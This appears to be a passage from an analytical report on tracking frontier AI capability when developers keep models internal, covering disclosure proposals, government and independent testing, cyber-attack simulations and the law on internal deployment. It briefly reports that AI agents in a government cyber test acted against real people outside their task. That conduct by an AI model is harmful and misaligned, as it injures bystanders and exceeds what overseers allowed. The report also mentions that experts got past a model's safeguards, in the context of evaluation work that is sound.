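| Date training finished | The date for the version that took the tests | Mistaking a change in release lag for a change in speed |
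| Release status | Internal, limited or general, and how the model differs from any released version | Crediting the public product with the internal model's ability |

Anthropic's disclosures about Model 2 lack a full set of scores because Anthropic did not run all its tests. OpenAI's perplexity chart gives scores on a common test set, but it plots models by release date, so release lag still affects the trend.

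The proposal by Charnock and colleagues overlaps with this list, but its purpose is to help outsiders judge the risks of internal use. They therefore also ask how independently models work, who has access and what safeguards apply. They suggest that companies disclose an internal model's scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, how it is related to released models and how its abilities differ from theirs. They also want companies to state what share of internal computing power runs those internal models. Their examples do not include the date training finished or the detailed test conditions, both of which a tracker needs to place a score on a trend.

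They name two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and acknowledge that the strongest models may soon reach the maximum score on both. Epoch needs at least four mid-range scores to place a model on the ECI, so those two alone would not be enough. Developers would have to add newer, harder tests, which cost more to run.

The reporting timetable proposed by Charnock and colleagues would help more. Companies would report scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Even if a company used only the 90-day deadline, it would report a new model's scores after 45 days on average, during which the frontier rises 1.7 ECI points. Under Anthropic's current cycle of risk reports, the average delay is two and a half to four months, during which the frontier rises 2.9 to 4.7 points.

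The main objection is that disclosure helps rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure could reveal a new training run long before release, and that news of a company's shift towards internal use could push competitors to make the same shift. Anthropic gave a related reason for its redactions in METR's report.

That argument is much stronger for methods than for scores. A competitor that learns how Anthropic trains its models can copy the technique, but it would have to work out for itself how to match a benchmark result. A score can still help rivals a little by showing that an approach works. OpenAI's announcement that a loss of 0.76 brought breakthroughs in mathematics gives every competitor a reason to spend more on pretraining. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

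OpenAI's decision to publish its loss data also weakens the case for other developers keeping comparable figures secret. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI would not have published the data if they were very sensitive commercially. OpenAI may simply have had less to lose than other developers, or more to gain from setting the industry's standard of measurement. Still, Microsoft made a similar disclosure within days, so at least one competitor preferred matching OpenAI's disclosure to exploiting it.

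Charnock and colleagues propose that companies share temporarily sensitive facts with auditors and regulators first and with the public after a short delay, while keeping the most sensitive details confidential. A delay protects a company's plans, but at the current rate each month of waiting puts the public 1.2 ECI points further behind. A fixed delay of one month would not change the measured speed of steady progress, provided the company stated the date it finished training each model.

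## Correcting the picture with government and independent tests

Some outsiders test models before release, so their results could inform the public about unreleased models without relying on developers' own scores. But developers choose which models outsiders may test, and the results usually come out on release day or later, when trackers can test the models themselves.

### From access to publication

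Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models before release. Both depend on agreements with developers. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Private evaluators such as METR negotiate their own terms.

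METR (2026) reports that for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a set-up guide for OpenAI's Codex software. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Testers don't always get the finished model. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it gave o3's testers early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, so its score understates the frontier. But an early checkpoint can also be stronger than the released version, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's Model 3.

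NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes the tests better at measuring what a model can do, but it also makes the results hard to combine with those of public trackers. If a trend starts with public versions that refuse some tasks and ends with a version that refuses nothing, part of the apparent progress comes from removing the safeguards.

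Evaluators may have too little time before launch to test everything. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration before the model came out. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on AISI's findings.

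Evaluators often publish their results only when the model is released. METR dates its evaluations of o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the days OpenAI released those models. Trackers got a score sooner than if METR had started testing on release day, but they still couldn't see the model during its release lag. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US and UK governments didn't publish their first joint test until November 2024, the month after Anthropic released the model, an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

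### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are a rare case of a government publishing detailed results for a model that never reached general release. The main test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

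The test gives partial credit, which makes it more informative than a pass or fail. A model that reaches step 22 has shown more ability than one that stops at step 5, even though neither takes over the network. However, the steps may differ greatly in difficulty, so completing 22 of 32 steps doesn't mean a model has 69% of the skill needed to take over the network.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and published its results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table also includes results for a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which AISI published in December.

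| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | — |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank similar models. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The newer version probably was stronger, though, because it also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that simulation before.

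AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of the frontier without a new release. A tracker that keeps only one score per model name, or uses only release dates, would miss this progress. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview once but kept improving it.

GPT-5.5 matched the first version's score, and it also tied with Mythos Preview on other cyber tests. But this test included so few attempts that the two models could still differ considerably.

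### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. In these tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The headline figure is the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises a year's growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold:

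2^(12/8) = 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) = 5.9

AISI made this estimate before including Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so neither model explains the change. Both then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI could therefore tell that both models had long horizons but could not measure their length.

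AISI also deliberately limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but makes every model look weaker. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would still improve with more.

The limit probably lowers the measured growth rate as well, because AISI finds that recent models gain the most from extra tokens. If removing the limit lengthened an older model's horizon by 20% and doubled the horizon of a model released a year later, a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would correspond to about 3.6 months without the limit. Removing the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because models would then succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

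### Why one model moves the trend so little

AISI ran the most direct check of how much Mythos Preview affects a trend. It fitted a doubling time to METR's 80% horizons for leading models since o1-preview, with and without Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. Over a year, the horizon would then grow 8-fold instead of 7.2-fold, a difference of about two and a half weeks of progress.

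The effect is small because a fitted line has to pass near all the earlier models too. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the usual method, adding one model changes the slope by:

change in slope = e × d / (S × (1 + 1/n) + d²)

Here, e is how far the new model lies above the old line, and n is the number of earlier models. The new model's date is d months after the average date of the earlier models, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the earlier models' dates from that average.

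Suppose nine record-setting models came out two months apart, with horizons doubling every 4.2 months. A tenth arrives two months later with a horizon twice as long as the trend line predicts, so e is one doubling. Then d is 10, S is 240, and the slope rises by 0.027 doublings a month, from 0.238 to 0.265. The doubling time falls to only 3.8 months, but the visible frontier immediately moves one doubling above the old trend, which is more than four months of progress.

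In the same example, a fall in the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4 would mean the new model's horizon was about 35% above the line, or nearly two months ahead. Because AISI rounded both doubling times, the 35% figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. Across that range, leaving out Mythos Preview distorted estimates of the current level more than estimates of the speed of progress since 2024.

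Leaving out an ordinary model can change a trend more than adding Mythos Preview does. When AISI left out one model at a time from its own cyber trend, before adding Mythos Preview, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5 months. The largest shift was 0.6 months, three times the effect of Mythos Preview on METR's trend.

This reassurance applies to a single missing model. If developers withhold every strong model for a year, the missing points all lie above the most recent end of the trend line, where they affect the slope most. AISI also left open in May whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, and a few more models above the trend would have helped to answer that question.

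### The test that AISI expected to last

By December, AISI described the progress since April as striking and saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber skills would slow. It based this partly on Zero Energy, a simulated network it had spent five months building. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

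GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens, while a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, never succeeded.

Steady progress could produce this jump from no successes to near-certain success if the test's difficulty falls between the abilities of two models. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%, but the test can't measure how much harder a network the model could have broken into.

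AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). They are a floor for the models' skill in the simulation, but they could overstate how well the models would attack real companies, because the network had no human defenders and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Counting only completed runs could also overstate GPT-6 Astra's performance if it would have failed the unfinished ones.

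AISI published the results 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which was late for anyone tracking the frontier. A safety pause may have contributed to the delay. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside their task, and it stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

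AISI's failed prediction also shows that access to unreleased models doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The institute had tested leading models early for years and still underestimated what would arrive within months. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, the published results can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of its rivals or several companies had passed the same point.

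Cyber tests are a better guide to the speed of AI progress than to any one model's general ability. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's broader software tasks, so cyber and software skills seem to have grown at similar rates. But a model can have a large lead in hacking and only a small lead in general ability, so converting its cyber score into ECI points could overestimate the general frontier.

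### What the US institute keeps to itself

CAISI has tested more unreleased models than its public reports cover. By May 2026, it had completed over 40 evaluations, including some of leading models "that remain unreleased", according to NIST. NIST's announcement gives no names, dates or scores for them. CAISI's new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the public may never see the results of those tests.

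CAISI publishes detailed results for models that anyone can download. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model. In another report, CAISI judged the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

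That comparison measures how far GLM-5.2 trails released American models, but unreleased models in either country could make the true gap between the countries wider or narrower. CAISI could probably say more about the American side than it has published.

One reason for the secrecy is that CAISI concentrates on skills that matter for national security, and a detailed result could show an attacker which model to steal or what to try with it. This is a weaker reason for withholding scores on ordinary mathematics or programming, which would be more useful for measuring a general trend.

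### What the law requires developers to report

Laws could supply data that voluntary testing misses, because companies can't opt out of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main American and European rules treat models that developers use only internally. The table summarises the three that are law.

| Rules | Do they reach internal models? | What the developer reports | Can the public see it? |
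|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the developer uses them "extensively", which the law doesn't define | Summaries of risks from internal use every three months | No, the summaries are confidential |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Summaries every three months; developers must also register | No, the summaries are confidential |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A detailed report when a model goes on the market; for internal systems, mainly a general safety framework | Not as a matter of course; the detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office |

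Kwon and Casper described the New York law as it stood in January 2026. Mondaq reported in April that the state had since finalised it, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these rules would give a tracker timely test results for unreleased models. California requires a summary of risk but not the underlying test results, and it has no independent way to check the summary. Officials may learn from the summary that a powerful internal model exists, but they can't place the model on a trend. In Europe, the developer submits the detailed report only when it puts the model on the market, so the release lag remains.

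The rules are also written as if a model were a finished product. A developer can keep training an internal model and connecting it to new tools, with no version number or launch to mark the change. SB 53 doesn't define which changes require a new report between the quarterly ones. The EU code requires a new assessment after a material change in capability, but the developer decides what counts as material. A report could therefore be out of date a few weeks after the developer files it.

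Regulators of other industries oversee products before they reach the market. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit plans and results to the regulator before and during trials. They also describe a circular problem for AI, because a regulator needs to know that a hidden model exists before it can ask for information about it. A proposed US federal law illustrates this problem. It would let officials request a company's code, data and models, but would have no means of enforcement against systems used only internally.

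Incident reports can reveal a hidden model by accident. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. But a count of incidents is a poor measure of capability, since a strong model with good safeguards may cause none.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. By early December, Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to carry out its pledge.

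Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model designs. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed.

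Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's work with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can see evidence the company won't publish because it could help malicious users or competitors, so the public gets the evaluators' conclusions instead.

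METR's November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration came from a project separate from the pledge. McCandlish wrote in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the work had begun well before the pledge was made.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

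Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Each evaluator gets the resources it needs for an agreed project, not the general access an employee has. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

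Anthropic's arrangement with METR is therefore close to what Amodei promised, apart from the excluded material, while OpenAI's is a set of pilot projects. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and neither arrangement is mainly meant to measure general capability. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so they could fully succeed without producing a score that Epoch could use.

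Embedded evaluators could measure the release lag, which tests near release can't do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that external testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. An evaluator with access throughout training could record when a model first reached a given score. Publishing that date after release would reveal the lag without exposing the training method, and a few years of such dates would show whether lags were growing.

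### Publishing results without naming the company

Developers may be more willing to share a score if competitors can't tell whose it is. METR tried part of this approach in its early 2026 pilot study of AI agents inside four leading developers. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and tried not to invite comparisons between them. In a progress report, METR (2026) argues that repeating such company-wide assessments is a much more promising way to assess the risks of misaligned AI than testing one model at its release. Repeated assessments are also a more promising way to measure the frontier, because a fixed schedule doesn't depend on developers' launch plans.

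The pilot may already have put a limit on the industry's level bias. According to a third-party digest of METR's report, none of the internal models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. If that is right, public documentation caught up with the companies' internal models within 9 to 13 weeks, depending on when in the assessment period each company shared its model. At 14 ECI points a year, the hidden progress would be at most about 2.5 to 3.5 points. However, not all publicly documented models had been released by then. Mythos Preview, for example, was not on general release.

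A pooled report could make this more precise by publishing the highest score among all the companies' internal models. Suppose the best internal models at four companies score 164, 166, 169 and 173 on the ECI, and the best released model scores 168. The report would publish 173, and readers could subtract 168 to find that the industry's level bias is 5 points. The company with the 169 model would learn that one of its three rivals is 4 points ahead, but not which one or how it got ahead.

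Publishing the average of the four scores would protect the companies better but would mislead readers. The average is 168, the same as the best released model's score, so readers would wrongly conclude that the companies had no stronger unreleased models. A range, such as "between 3 and 6 points ahead of the best released model", would be a better compromise.

techUK describes AISI's first trends report as presenting aggregated results from over 30 models to show general trends. Such a report can show the direction and rough speed of progress without exposing individual companies. To correct the frontier, it would also have to include the best unreleased models and give the dates on which AISI tested them.

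Another option is to give models codenames, as METR did for Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders could still plot these models because METR gave their training dates. The codenames hid the products but not the developer, since the study covered only one company. In a study that pooled models from several companies, codenames could hide both, although a distinctive pattern of scores might still reveal a company.

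Any pooled figure depends on which companies take part. METR let companies leave its pilot without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their private information. In the example, if the company with the 173 model left, the highest remaining score would be 169 and the apparent bias would shrink from 5 points to 1. The company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to leave, so a pooled report should at least include how many companies started and how many finished.

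The tests also have to be hard enough to show a gap between internal and released models. According to the same digest, the best agents in the pilot had almost reached the limit of METR's task collection. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Running the same tests in both rounds would also show how quickly the gap is changing. If the best internal model were 1 point ahead of the best released one in the first round and 5 points ahead six months later, the best internal score would be rising 8 points a year faster than the best released score.
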